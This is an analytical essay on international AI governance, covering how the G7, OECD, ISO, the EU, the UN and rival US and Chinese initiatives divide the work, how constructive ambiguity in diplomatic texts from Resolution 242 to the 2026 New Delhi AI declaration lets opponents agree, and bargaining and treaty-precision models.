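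The G7 has no permanent staff to follow up such a code, so it turned to the OECD, which opened a reporting framework in February 2025. Organisations answer a common questionnaire about, for example, how they identify risks, protect their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations reported in the first round, among them Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The G7 supplied the political pressure and the OECD supplied staff and a method, and neither would probably have obtained these reports alone. This is a reasonable but modest case of complementarity. The OECD does not verify the answers, and a reader who learns that two companies test for robustness cannot tell whose systems are more robust.

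ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission define robustness more exactly, as a system's ability to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances. In 2023 they published a method for checking neural networks mathematically. A tester chooses an input and a range of small changes to it, then tries to prove that no change within the range alters the result. For a medical image, the range might be changes in brightness of up to 2 per cent. The standard helps the tester carry out the check, but someone else has to decide whether 2 per cent is enough for a hospital.

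The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lives. It leaves most of the detail to harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. A company that follows one is presumed to comply with the corresponding part of the law. Committees made up largely of engineers and company representatives therefore do much of the interpreting of "appropriate". The legal scholars Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius warned in 2021 that much of the real rule-making would take place in these committees, which have little experience with fundamental rights.

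European committees have adopted ISO's AI vocabulary, including its definition of robustness, but ISO's approach to risk did not carry over so easily. ISO's standard for managing AI in organisations treats risk as the effect of uncertainty, which in practice means uncertainty about an organisation's own objectives. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, and is concerned with harm to people's health, safety and rights. If a bank's credit model works badly for a small group of applicants, the bank could reasonably call this a minor risk to its business, even though it is a serious risk for those applicants. The Commission's research centre identified this mismatch, and the European committees began writing their own risk standards.

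Another gap lies between the G7 and the EU. The Hiroshima code applies to developers of the most advanced systems, whereas the EU AI Act's robustness duty applies to systems with high-risk uses, such as recruitment, whether or not they are advanced. An AI company's Hiroshima report may describe its language model in detail without showing whether a recruitment tool built on that model meets that duty.

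EU legislators postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. This is good evidence that the law and the standards complement each other, since legislators who thought the Act would work nearly as well without standards would have had little reason to wait. Relying on complements also has a drawback, because a delay in one body held up the other.

ISO has an advantage over the G7 and the OECD because Chinese experts sit on the committee that drafts its AI standards, while China has no vote in the other two bodies. The American standards institute runs the committee's secretariat, and the committee held its first meeting in Beijing in 2018. American and Chinese specialists therefore work on the same definitions even though their governments support rival organisations. This cooperation probably lasts because the questions are narrow. Participants can agree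 on how to measure a drop in performance without agreeing on which systems a government should ban.

### The first Global Dialogue

The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance is open to every UN member, so countries can attend without choosing a side. The UN launched it in September 2025 and held consultations on several continents before the two-day session in Geneva in July 2026. Its co-chairs, diplomats Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, published an 18-page summary on 8 September.

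The summary identifies areas of broad convergence, and the protection of children from AI-related harm was a recurring theme. In NYU Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij argues that including all countries on formally equal terms makes the process legitimate but also makes it hard to get beyond the lowest common denominator. The first session mainly tested the format. The second, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, has a more demanding task, as its co-chairs will be expected to work towards common understandings on priority areas.

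Many of the topics governments discussed in Geneva also come up at the G7, the OECD and a separate series of AI summits. To complement those bodies, the Dialogue would have to produce something they can use. Child protection is a plausible area for this. If nearly all governments named the same few harms to children, ISO could write tests for them and the OECD could add questions about them to its reporting framework. Developing countries with no vote in the OECD would then have influenced what companies report to it.

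However, nothing forces governments to take this step, whereas binding treaties did in the dispute over genetically modified crops. A government that dislikes the co-chairs' summary can ignore it without legal consequences. Universal membership satisfies Gehring and Faude's first condition, but the commitments are too weak to satisfy the second, which is that members suffer when rules clash.

### The San Francisco Declaration and China's objection

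In November 2026 the United States and nine other countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026) lists the others as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, and deals with the security of the industry rather than with what AI systems may do.

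The declaration defines its terms broadly. *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Guancha, reports that "sensitive technologies" include software, materials and technical knowledge, along with the parts and equipment needed to make them, and that "critical infrastructure" includes ports, logistics, energy systems and digital platforms. The signatories agreed to reduce their dependence on particular suppliers and to respond together to economic coercion, but they did not adopt a common list of controlled technologies or binding export restrictions. The US State Department proposed five working groups, including one on AI in key industries and one on policy frameworks that encourage innovation.

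China's government objected within a day. According to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理* (2026), foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning described AI as the common wealth of humanity and said that countries should not draw ideological lines or form closed, exclusive circles. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, more bluntly accused the signatories of politicising and blockading the AI supply chain.

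WAICO's open membership gives China some standing to make this complaint, but so far the two projects have attracted different countries. None of the WAICO members named above signed the San Francisco Declaration, and India, which signed it, declined to join WAICO. The two could coexist quite well if only their tasks mattered, since a country might secure its chip supply through Pax Silica and train its officials through WAICO.

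In August 2026 the American government was drafting a letter to tell 35 countries that they could not belong to both camps, according to *China's AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (Stanciuc, 2026). Analysts in *Indonesia's AI ambitions test US-China balancing act* (Yuniar, 2026) warned that membership of WAICO could limit Indonesia's access to American AI models and technology. The American policy is the most damaging development of 2026 for the theory of divided work, because countries in both camps have the strongest interest in making the two sets of rules compatible, and the policy would push them to leave one.

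Pax Silica may fit better with European law. Guancha, citing the Financial Times, reported that Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to sign the declaration within the week. It added that some EU governments worried that the broad American approach could restrict their freedom to regulate. If the four sign, they will be politically committed to Pax Silica as well as bound by the AI Act, so they will have a strong reason to prevent a conflict between the two.

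### A central body or a stronger regime complex

Some writers would prefer a single world organisation for AI to all this overlap. Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp examined the idea in 2020 by comparing other international regimes, and found that a central body could have more political power and would be more efficient. Efficiency matters most to poor countries, since a small foreign ministry can staff one organisation more easily than the half-dozen meetings on AI held in the summer of 2026. A well-designed central body might also deter forum shopping.

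Cihon, Maas and Kemp also found strong arguments against a central body. A large organisation can be slow to act and hard to reform, which is a serious fault when the technology changes every few months. It also faces a trade-off between breadth and depth, because strict rules drive states away and rules that suit everyone tend to be weak. Several smaller forums can experiment, and they sometimes coordinate without a central authority. Cihon, Maas and Kemp concluded that a well-designed central body for a coherent set of issues could be beneficial, but that a badly designed one might be worse than fragmentation. They recommended watching whether the existing institutions organised themselves.

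Huw Roberts and colleagues argued in 2024 that an ambitious new organisation is unrealistic because AI is too central to competition between states, existing international institutions are too dysfunctional, and governments are too divided on priorities. They proposed instead to strengthen the present regime complex by improving coordination between its institutions and giving them more capacity. This approach would also keep governance flexible, and progress in one institution could encourage progress in another.

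Events since then support Roberts and colleagues on the feasibility of a central body. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. China founded an organisation open to the whole world, and the United States has not joined. Any central body created under these conditions would lack at least one of the two countries with the most advanced AI.

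Their hope that better coordination would strengthen the whole complex has only partly come true so far. The Western bodies coordinate fairly well, as the OECD's work for the G7 shows, and ISO has kept American and Chinese experts in one committee. There is almost no coordination between WAICO and Pax Silica. More staff for the OECD would not change that, because China has no vote there. Extra effort would probably achieve more in the G20, APEC, ISO and the Global Dialogue, where the American and Chinese governments already have seats.

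The strongest argument for centralisation is that one country's AI could endanger everyone, for example by escaping its developers' control. Institutions with separate memberships cannot divide this work, because good rules in one group do not protect it from accidents in the other. Centralisation would not require a world organisation, however. An agreement between the United States and China, which have most of the computing power in the largest AI supercomputers, could cover most of the most dangerous development. It would have few members and could be strict, like the narrow central regime that Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought might work. Its main weakness would be that the other 191 UN members would have no say in rules meant to protect them.

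## How imprecise wording lets opponents agree

Governments must write a text that all of them will sign, whichever institution they use. They often do this through constructive ambiguity, although much of the wording diplomats call by that name is not ambiguous in the strict sense.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and generality

"Security" is ambiguous in AI agreements because it can mean protecting an AI system from hackers or protecting a country from its rivals. Two governments might both sign a promise of "secure AI", after which one tests its companies' models for weaknesses and the other restricts chip exports. Negotiators who depend on the ambiguity avoid asking which meaning is intended, because the question would expose the difference.

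A vague term has no sharp boundary. Two governments may agree that an AI system is "trustworthy" when people have good reason to rely on it, and still disagree about particular systems. A program that misses one tumour in 10,000 is probably trustworthy and one that misses every third tumour is not, but the word sets no cutoff between them. Asking what the other side means would not settle the disagreement. The parties would have to choose a maximum error rate, and they might not agree on one.

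A general term covers a broad class of cases. OECD members define "AI system" to cover machine-based systems that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content or decisions. The term clearly applies to chatbots and spam filters, and it will apply to many products that nobody has invented yet. Generality helps opponents agree because neither side has to list the cases they would fight over. "AI system" is also vague in borderline cases, where engineers disagree about whether a simple statistical formula infers anything.

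### Withdrawal "from territories"

In the best-known example of productive ambiguity, the drafters left out one word. Israel had captured Sinai, the Gaza Strip, the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights in June 1967. By November, the UN Security Council was considering several rival draft resolutions. India, Mali and Nigeria wanted Israel to withdraw from all the territory it had occupied, while Israel rejected a return to the pre-war lines. On 22 November the Council unanimously adopted a British draft.

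The English text of the UN Security Council's *Resolution 242* (1967) lists two principles for a lasting peace. One is the withdrawal of Israeli forces "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The other is an end to the state of war, with every state living within "secure and recognized boundaries". Because "territories" appears without "the" or "all", readers can take the phrase to mean some or all of the territories.

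The equally official French text has "des territoires occupés". After the French word for withdrawal, "des" is a contraction of "de les", meaning "from the", and French writers who meant only some territories would normally write "de territoires". Most readers therefore take the French version to require withdrawal from all the occupied territories.

The record of the debate, the UN Security Council's *1382nd Meeting* (1967), shows that the delegates knew they read the wording differently. Before the vote, India's representative said he understood the draft to require withdrawal from all the territories, which he listed, though he accepted that the parties could agree on adjustments. Lord Caradon, the British sponsor, did not contradict him but replied that delegations were free to state their own interpretations and that only the resolution would bind them. After the vote, Israel's foreign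 minister, Abba Eban, told the Indian delegate not to read into the text words that the drafters had deliberately excluded. The French representative then said that the French text was unambiguous on withdrawal.

Each side could rely on something in the resolution. Egypt and Jordan, which accepted it, could cite the French version and a preamble on the "inadmissibility of the acquisition of territory by war". The Israeli government could cite the missing word and the promise of secure boundaries, which it took to mean that it need not withdraw before a peace settlement. Syria's representative rejected the draft, complaining that it set no time limit for withdrawal. Caradon, Eban and two other diplomats later published a joint volume on the resolution, which *Security Council Resolution 242 at Twenty Five* cites by its subtitle, "A Case Study in Diplomatic Ambiguity".

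The immediate benefit of the imprecise wording was a UN envoy. Nigeria's delegate explained that the earlier three-country draft had lacked only the parties' readiness to cooperate with a UN representative. After the vote, the Secretary-General appointed the Swedish diplomat Gunnar Jarring, who spent more than three years going between the governments. In February 1971 he asked Egypt to commit itself to peace and Israel to leave Sinai. Egypt's government expressed willingness, with conditions, but Israel's government answered that it would not withdraw to the pre-war lines. The mission stalled over the extent of withdrawal, which the drafters had left open.

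Egypt and Syria went to war with Israel again in 1973. Egypt and Israel settled their part of the dispute in a 1979 treaty, which specified the boundary and a timetable for Israel to leave the whole of Sinai. No such text exists for the West Bank, East Jerusalem or the Golan Heights. According to Fanack's *UNSC Resolution 242 November 22 1967*, almost every government except Israel's still reads Resolution 242 as covering all the territory. In November 2025 the Council adopted a resolution on Gaza that did not mention Resolution 242. Arab Center Washington DC's *What is missing from UNSC Resolution 2803?* (2025) criticises the omission.

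The missing word did not cause these wars, and a clearer resolution would probably not have passed. France's representative conceded that the Council could not agree on the more explicit drafts. But the ambiguity let both sides accept Resolution 242 while refusing what the other believed it required, so Jarring could learn very little from their acceptance about what they would do.

### Deliberate ambiguity after 242

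The phrase "constructive ambiguity" is usually attributed to Henry Kissinger, the American secretary of state, who mediated between Egypt and Israel after the 1973 war. Israeli forces had surrounded an Egyptian army near the Suez Canal, and Egypt wanted them to return to the lines of 22 October. In November both governments agreed to hold talks "to settle the question" of that return as part of an agreement on separating their forces. Egyptian negotiators could treat this as a commitment to go back, and Israeli negotiators as an agenda item. The ambiguity worked because the two sides signed a disengagement agreement in January 1974, under which Israel withdrew from the canal altogether, before anyone had to decide which reading was right.

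Diplomats had used the method long before Kissinger. Byers (2004), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, quotes an American lawyer, Richard Bilder, who observed in 1962 that broad language often leaves a problem "for later resolution". Michael Byers, a professor of international law, also gives five examples, each of which shows a different technique:

- Drafters of a 1974 UN charter on economic rights used general language on compensation for seized foreign property, so that both sides could keep positions they had held for almost a century.
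- Negotiators of the 1979 convention against hostage-taking stayed silent on whether a state may use force to rescue hostages abroad, three years after Israel had done so at Entebbe in Uganda.
- The TRIPS Agreement on patents contains conflicting provisions. Governments may exclude plants from patents, but they must protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system.
- Resolution 242 differs between its two language versions. According to a French jurist whom Byers cites, some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French.
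- In 1975 the UN General Assembly passed two contradictory resolutions on Korea on the same day. One called the armistice indispensable to peace, and the other ruled out a durable peace while it lasted.

The patent example also suggests that postponing a dispute through ambiguous wording can favour the side whose position better fits the rest of the treaty. Governments promised to review the plant provision after four years, and Byers expected the review to favour those who wanted plant patents, because the treaty's purpose is to strengthen intellectual property.

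*Still agreeing to disagree* (Byers, 2021) identifies five forms of constructive ambiguity in Security Council resolutions on the use of force. The devices it examines include redundancies, contradictions and imprecise terms. Its main case, as in Byers's earlier article on the subject, is Resolution 1441 on Iraq, which the Council adopted unanimously in November 2002 after eight weeks of negotiation.

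American and British lawyers argued that Resolution 1441 allowed their governments to invade Iraq. The Council had authorised force against Iraq in 1990 and, in their view, had only suspended that authority when it set ceasefire terms in 1991. In the new resolution, the Council found Iraq in "material breach" of those terms and warned of "serious consequences", which they said revived that authority. Opponents replied that the Council had not used its customary phrase for authorising force, "all necessary means", and had agreed only to meet and consider any further breach.

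Byers argues that the governments used ambiguity deliberately and strategically, so he rejects some scholars' view that such drafting is a design weakness. His earlier article explains why opponents of the war might have wanted an ambiguous resolution. The American president had made clear that he intended to remove Saddam Hussein, and without a resolution he might have justified the invasion as self-defence against a threat that was not yet imminent. If other governments had accepted that justification, the rules on the use of force would have become looser for everyone. An ambiguous resolution gave Washington a narrower excuse, so France and Russia could limit the damage to the rules while still calling the war illegal.

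Byers cites press reports that support this account. In February 2003 the French ambassador reportedly urged American officials to drop their request for a second resolution and rely on their own reading of the first. He warned that if they asked and failed, nobody would doubt that the war was illegal.

This answers the charge of careless drafting well, but it does not show that the ambiguity did more good than harm. The war began four months after the vote, and nobody can observe how the rules would have fared without the resolution. Byers also notes that the Council worded its next resolutions on Iraq very precisely, which suggests some members did not want to repeat the experience.

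The UN Security Council's 2011 resolution on Libya gives critics of ambiguity a stronger case. It authorised "all necessary measures" to protect civilians, which could mean shielding towns from attack or bombing government forces until the regime fell. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Problem with Strategic Ambiguity and Humanitarian Intervention* warned that the quality that makes ambiguity attractive at first causes trouble later. NATO's air campaign continued until Muammar Gaddafi's government had lost power. That October, Russia and China vetoed a resolution on Syria, and the Russian ambassador cited the Libyan experience as a reason. Ambiguity in one agreement can therefore make a later negotiation on another subject harder.

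Security Council members still use this method. Their 2025 Gaza resolution authorises a stabilisation force to use "all necessary measures" but calls the situation a threat to "regional" peace instead of the usual "international" peace. Chatham House's *What is Security Council Resolution 2803, and what does it mean* (2025) called this a compromise that fudged whether the resolution came under Chapter VII, the part of the UN Charter on enforcement.

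### Why governments sign such texts

Imprecise wording most visibly helps a government with its domestic audience. British voters were sceptical about the Iraq war, and the wording of Resolution 1441 gave their government a legal argument that was at least respectable. Syria, then a member of the Security Council, could vote for the resolution to placate the United States without appearing to give in. The Carolina Principles give European and American ministers a similar choice of explanations.

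Postponing a dispute also lets practical work start. UN weapons inspectors returned to Iraq within weeks of Resolution 1441, after an absence of almost four years. The delay is useful if the work changes what the parties want or makes the question obsolete, as it did at the Suez Canal in 1974. Delay can also do harm, because positions may harden in the meantime. Israel began building settlements in the occupied territories within months of the 1967 war, and each one made withdrawal more difficult.

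It is less clear that imprecise wording makes drafting easier. Vague and general terms do save effort, since drafters who require an "appropriate" error rate don't have to set one for every kind of product. But deliberate ambiguity about a known dispute can take more work. Negotiators spent eight weeks on the five pages of Resolution 1441 because both camps had to examine every phrase for how the other might use it. In 1967 the American delegate gave up an amendment on limiting the arms race in the Middle East because any change might have upset the balance of Resolution 242. Imprecise wording therefore saves effort mainly on cases that nobody has thought about yet.

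States can also apply imprecise texts to new circumstances without amending them. Article 51 of the UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against "armed attack" but does not specify who the attacker must be. Martínez Esponda (2023), in *Norm-instability as a Strategy in International Lawmaking*, reports that the drafters in 1945 never discussed attacks by non-state groups. After the September 2001 attacks, the United States and its allies invoked the article against al-Qaeda, and from 2014 a coalition invoked it against the Islamic State group in Syria.

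This flexibility leaves the law unsettled. The United States, Australia and Canada argued that they could act in Syria because its government was unwilling or unable to stop the group, while France, Germany and Britain avoided that argument. Brazil and Mexico openly doubted that Article 51 applied at all. Martínez Esponda argues that some governments prefer to keep such a rule unstable because they can then act without having to change the law. An AI treaty that applied to "AI systems" in general could likewise cover new models without renegotiation, but governments with the most advanced companies and the largest legal staffs would probably have the most influence over what it required. Byers similarly argues that ambiguous rules on the use of force give powerful states more room to influence how those rules are applied.

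### A bargaining example

A small calculation shows when imprecision is worth these drawbacks. Two states are negotiating how strict AI rules should be on a scale from 0 to 10. One wants 0 and the other 10. An agreement gives each state 4, minus 1 for every point between the strictness it prefers and the strictness it has to practise. Without an agreement, both get 0.

Suppose two states are negotiating a rule on AI that can be set anywhere from 0 to 10. The first prefers 0 and the second prefers 10. Each gains 4 from an agreement and loses 1 for every point between the rule it prefers and the rule it follows. If the agreement fixes the rule at 5, each state gets 4 − 5 = −1, so neither signs. If the text is vague enough to allow anything from 2 to 8, the first state follows 2 and the second follows 8. Each then gets 4 − 2 = +2, so both sign.

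That result assumes that the agreement is worth 4 no matter how differently the two states behave. If the gain instead falls by 0.5 for every point of difference in practice, the difference of 8 − 2 = 6 points reduces it from 4 to 1, and each state again gets 1 − 2 = −1.

The same reasoning works for a text of any width. Let w be the width of the range that the text allows, centred on 5, and let k be the loss per point of difference in practice. Each state then gets

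4 − (5 − w/2) − kw = −1 + w(0.5 − k)

A wider range helps both states when k is below 0.5, makes no difference when k is exactly 0.5, and makes matters worse when k is higher. For the range from 2 to 8, the agreement is worth signing only if k is below one third. Imprecise wording therefore helps only when having an agreement matters more than similar conduct.

An agreement to hold yearly talks on AI or to keep a hotline open is useful even if the two governments regulate their companies quite differently. Mutual recognition of safety tests depends much more on similar regulation, because regulators will not accept each other's certificates if one side's tests are much weaker. Limits on AI that could endanger people in every country also depend heavily on similar regulation. An incompletely theorized agreement, in which the parties settle what to do but not why, avoids the problem of differing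 regulation because the parties agree on the conduct itself.

Courts also change the calculation, because the two states could sign the text allowing 2 to 8 and a tribunal could later rule that it means 8 for both.

| Arrangement | State that wants 0 | State that wants 10 |
|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Rule fixed at 5 | −1 | −1 |
| Range of 2 to 8, differences cost nothing | +2 | +2 |
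| Range of 2 to 8, each point of difference costs 0.5 | −1 | −1 |
| Range of 2 to 8, tribunal later chooses 8 | −4 | +2 |

If the tribunal is equally likely to choose 2 or 8, each state can expect the average of +2 and −4, which is −1, the same as under the fixed rule. Two cautious states would not sign, but two optimistic ones might, since each expects to gain if it thinks its own reading has more than a two-thirds chance of winning. Byers thought that the Council's members probably believed in their own readings of Resolution 1441. American and British lawyers looked to the purpose of a resolution, while many others wanted explicit wording before accepting that force was authorised. No court had the power to settle the matter, which made the ambiguity safer for both camps. EU member states that agree on vague wording in the AI Act lack that protection, because the EU's Court of Justice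 can decide what the words mean.

### Evidence from environmental treaties

Environmental treaties vary enough in precision to allow a rough test of these ideas. The 1987 Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to cut certain ozone-destroying chemicals by fixed percentages from fixed dates. The 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change set a common temperature goal but let governments write their own pledges. *Agree to Disagree?* (Kassab and Zaki, 2020) models countries negotiating over how precise a treaty should be. The countries differ in institutional capacity (a government's ability to achieve the policy results it wants), and each knows only its own.

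The steps of the model appear in Kassab's slides for *Agree to Disagree?* (2020). Let a be the treaty's precision, from 0 for completely vague to 1 for completely precise. Let r be what it costs a government to defy a treaty it has ratified, for example in lost credibility. The government then moves a fraction γ of the way from what it would achieve alone to the treaty's standard, where

γ = ar / (1 + ar)

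If the treaty is completely vague, γ is 0 and the government carries on as before without breaking any promise. If it is completely precise, the government moves half of the way when r = 1 and three quarters when r = 3. Even complete precision has no effect if defiance has no consequences. Precision and enforcement are therefore complements in the strict sense.

Each country then decides whether to ratify. A country that joins benefits because its membership raises the standard for all the other members, but it also commits itself to more effort. The benefit grows in proportion to γ and the cost with the square of γ, so countries far from the standard are put off by precise wording. Take a treaty with nine members, including the newcomer, and a standard of 9, with benefits and costs scaled to 1. A country that would achieve 3 alone has a gap of 6. If γ is one quarter, joining brings it a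 benefit of 2 at a cost of about 1.1, so it ratifies. If γ is one half, the benefit is 4 and the cost is 4.5, so it stays out.

This is the familiar trade-off between a treaty's depth and its membership, but the published version of the study, Kassab and Zaki's *Agree to disagree?* (2025), limits it to cases where countries' capacities are very uneven or many countries have little capacity. When most have moderate or high capacity, a more precise treaty attracts more members. On this reasoning, OECD members could adopt a precise AI agreement, while a treaty open to all UN members would have to be vaguer or lose many of them, since some governments have specialist AI regulators and others have almost none.

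Kassab and Zaki studied ratifications between 1995 and 2018 of five treaties: the Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement. They scored each treaty's precision on six criteria, including numerical targets, monitoring, sanctions and incentives for developing countries. Governments were more likely to ratify when others already had, though large differences in capacity weakened this effect. They were less likely to ratify vague agreements, and those that did tended to have higher carbon dioxide emissions.

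These results count against the idea that imprecise wording reliably attracts members, but the evidence is thin. With five treaties, the index takes at most five values, and the treaties differ in more than precision. Ozone-destroying chemicals had few makers, who soon had substitutes to sell, whereas cutting carbon dioxide affects most of an economy. Nearly every country eventually joined all five treaties, so the ratification data mostly reflect how quickly they joined. Sanctions and incentives also have more to do with a treaty's enforcement and funding than with its wording. If a government ratified the Montreal Protocol early because it came with money for developing countries, this would appear in the index partly as an effect of precision.

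Ambiguity may also affect how much governments promise. Tørstad and Wiborg (2023), in *Commitment Ambiguity and Ambition in Climate Pledges*, found that ambiguity leads states to make cautious pledges, which they then keep more often. Some states with ambiguous targets would pledge more if there were less ambiguity. A high rate of compliance with a vague AI agreement could therefore mean only that its members had promised little.

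## The Paris and New Delhi AI declarations and the US–China talks

The Trump administration refused to sign the Paris declaration on AI in February 2025 but endorsed the New Delhi declaration in February 2026. Both were non-binding and came from the same series of international summits. The administration opposed international AI rules throughout this period, so the differences between the two texts give some idea of what wording it could accept.

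France and India chaired the Paris summit on 10 and 11 February 2025, with participants from more than 100 countries. Fifty-eight states, the EU and the African Union Commission signed its Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet. China signed, but the United States and the United Kingdom did not. India hosted the next summit in New Delhi a year later. The United States and the United Kingdom endorsed its declaration, as did China, Russia, Iran, Israel and Ukraine.

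### The two texts side by side

The table compares the Paris statement, as the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published it, with the New Delhi declaration from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

| Term | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 | Room for different readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusive | in the title and four times in the text | absent | wide: access for poor countries, or equal treatment within a country |
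| Sustainable | "sustainable for people and the planet" | absent; "energy efficient" instead | wide: the environment, or lasting growth |
| Secure | "safe, secure and trustworthy" | "secure, trustworthy and robust" | wide: protecting AI systems, or protecting people from them |
| Trustworthy | present | present | vague: no test or threshold |
| Voluntary | once, about earlier commitments | ten times | almost none |
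| Industry-led | absent | "industry-led voluntary measures" | some: how much is left to government |
| National sovereignty | absent; countries' "ownership of their transition strategies" | "respecting national sovereignty" | wide: freedom from foreign rules, or from foreign suppliers |
| Governance | five times | absent | none in New Delhi, since nobody used the word |

"Inclusive" is ambiguous in the Paris statement. A government could take inclusive AI to mean that poor countries get access to the technology, or that women and speakers of minority languages get equal treatment, since the signatories also called for gender equality and linguistic diversity. The New Delhi endorsers avoided the word but kept some of the idea, writing that AI's benefits should be "shared by humanity" and that AI could "uplift all sections of society".

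The change from "sustainable" to "energy efficient" made the text more precise. The Paris declaration used "sustainable" to describe economic growth as well as the energy use of AI infrastructure. An energy-efficient system uses less power for the same work, although one government may want that to protect the climate and another to lower electricity bills.

The New Delhi declaration dropped the word "safe" and kept "secure", which remained ambiguous. Its endorsers wrote only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". An AFP report in Free Malaysia Today took this as caution about risks ranging from misinformation to new pathogens, none of which the declaration mentions. A cybersecurity official could just as easily read it as a reference to hacking.

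The clearest point in the New Delhi declaration is that it creates no duties. It uses "voluntary" ten times, and its endorsers "take note" of attached initiatives six times, a phrase that acknowledges the initiatives without promising to join them. Its main sentence on security recognises the importance of industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks". The sentence does not rank the three, so an American official can emphasise the first and a European official the last.

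Governments also linked sovereignty to different plans. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the summit that real AI sovereignty meant "owning and using best-in-class technology". *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios 2026) shows that he hoped countries would buy that technology from American companies. At the same summit, the EU launched a competition to develop sovereign European models, which would make Europe less dependent on those companies. Both plans are compatible with "respecting national sovereignty", because the phrase only means that governments should not interfere with one another.

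### Why two governments refused Paris

The British government wanted a clearer text. Baroness Twycross (2025), a minister, wrote to another member of the House of Lords that the government agreed with much of the declaration but found too little "practical clarity on global governance" and thought it did not adequately address "harder questions around national security". The government had signed separate agreements on sustainability and cybersecurity at the same summit, so sustainability itself was not the obstacle. A spokesperson for the prime minister also denied that Britain was following the United States, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*.

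The complaint about national security applied partly to the whole series of summits. The Council of the EU's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), a draft from 7 February, has a footnote limiting it to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. That limit excluded military uses, but the signatories could still have written about criminals who use civilian AI to attack computer networks or develop weapons.

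Reuters reported that the American government did not immediately explain its refusal to sign. Vice President JD Vance, who led the delegation, warned in Paris against "excessive regulation", according to DW (2025). Laura Caroli reported in CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* that the Americans objected to the emphasis on multilateralism and the references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. The signatories also reaffirmed their commitment to launch the UN's Global Dialogue and scientific panel, a commitment that would have been awkward for a government that rejected international control of AI.

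Kratsios was more explicit a year later in New Delhi, where he criticised "ideological, risk-focused obsessions, such as climate or equity" and gave the UN's Global Dialogue as an example of a forum with "a general atmosphere of fear". A 2026 speech cannot prove why the government refused in 2025, but this one matches what Caroli reported at the time.

Timing may also have mattered. Diplomats and experts usually work on a summit declaration for weeks, as Worldcrunch pointed out, and Trump had been back in office for only three weeks when the Paris summit ended. His officials had little chance to shape the Paris text, but they had a year before New Delhi. The French hosts made few changes in the last days. They replaced a sentence about mapping existing areas of AI governance with a weaker one taking note of discussions in international forums, but kept the words "inclusive" and "sustainable".

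More detail on global governance might have won over the British, but it would probably have made the text even less acceptable to the Americans. Vaguer wording would have had the opposite problem.

### How many governments endorsed New Delhi

Published totals for New Delhi differ mainly because India's government kept adding names. When it released the declaration on 21 February, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it (Daily Sabah, *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026). The organisations were the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. Bangladesh's endorsement brought the total to 89, the number given in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Costa Rica and Guatemala brought it to 91, which the Indian electronics ministry announced on 24 February (IANS,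 *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*, 2026). Colombia has also joined, and the foreign ministry's list now has 92 names.

Both this total and the 60 names in Paris include the EU and all 27 of its member states. Without those 28 names, the number of signatories doubled from 32 to 64.

Djibouti, Monaco, Nigeria, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, the Vatican and the African Union Commission signed in Paris but are not on the New Delhi list. An absence may reflect an objection or just a slow bureaucracy, as Colombia's late addition to the list suggests.

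The Carolina Principles are harder to compare because the official announcement, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026), refers to G20 member ministers as a group. Lutnick's figure of "all 20 countries" leaves it unclear who endorsed them, since the G20's 21 members are 19 countries, the EU and the African Union.

### Vague wording or acceptable content

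Vague wording alone cannot explain why the American government endorsed the New Delhi declaration, because the Paris text was vague too. According to Caroli, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, urged countries not to sign the Paris statement because it found the wording extremely vague.

The content, however, moved towards the American position. The New Delhi declaration omits human rights, gender equality, market concentration and the UN's AI bodies, all of which the Paris declaration mentioned. MeriTalk, an American news site on government technology, noted that the declaration's emphasis on industry-led measures and frameworks that enable innovation fitted the Trump administration's positions. Even the phrase "promoting the public interest" resembled Kratsios's speech, in which he called policy frameworks "that safeguard the public interest" necessary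 for public trust.

The endorsements did not depend on last-minute bargaining over the wording. The final text makes only small corrections to a revised draft that circulated among EU governments on 10 February, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026). India's government delayed the declaration by a day to collect more signatures. The draft does not show which governments had asked for which changes before 10 February, so the Americans may have influenced the text or may have liked what India proposed.

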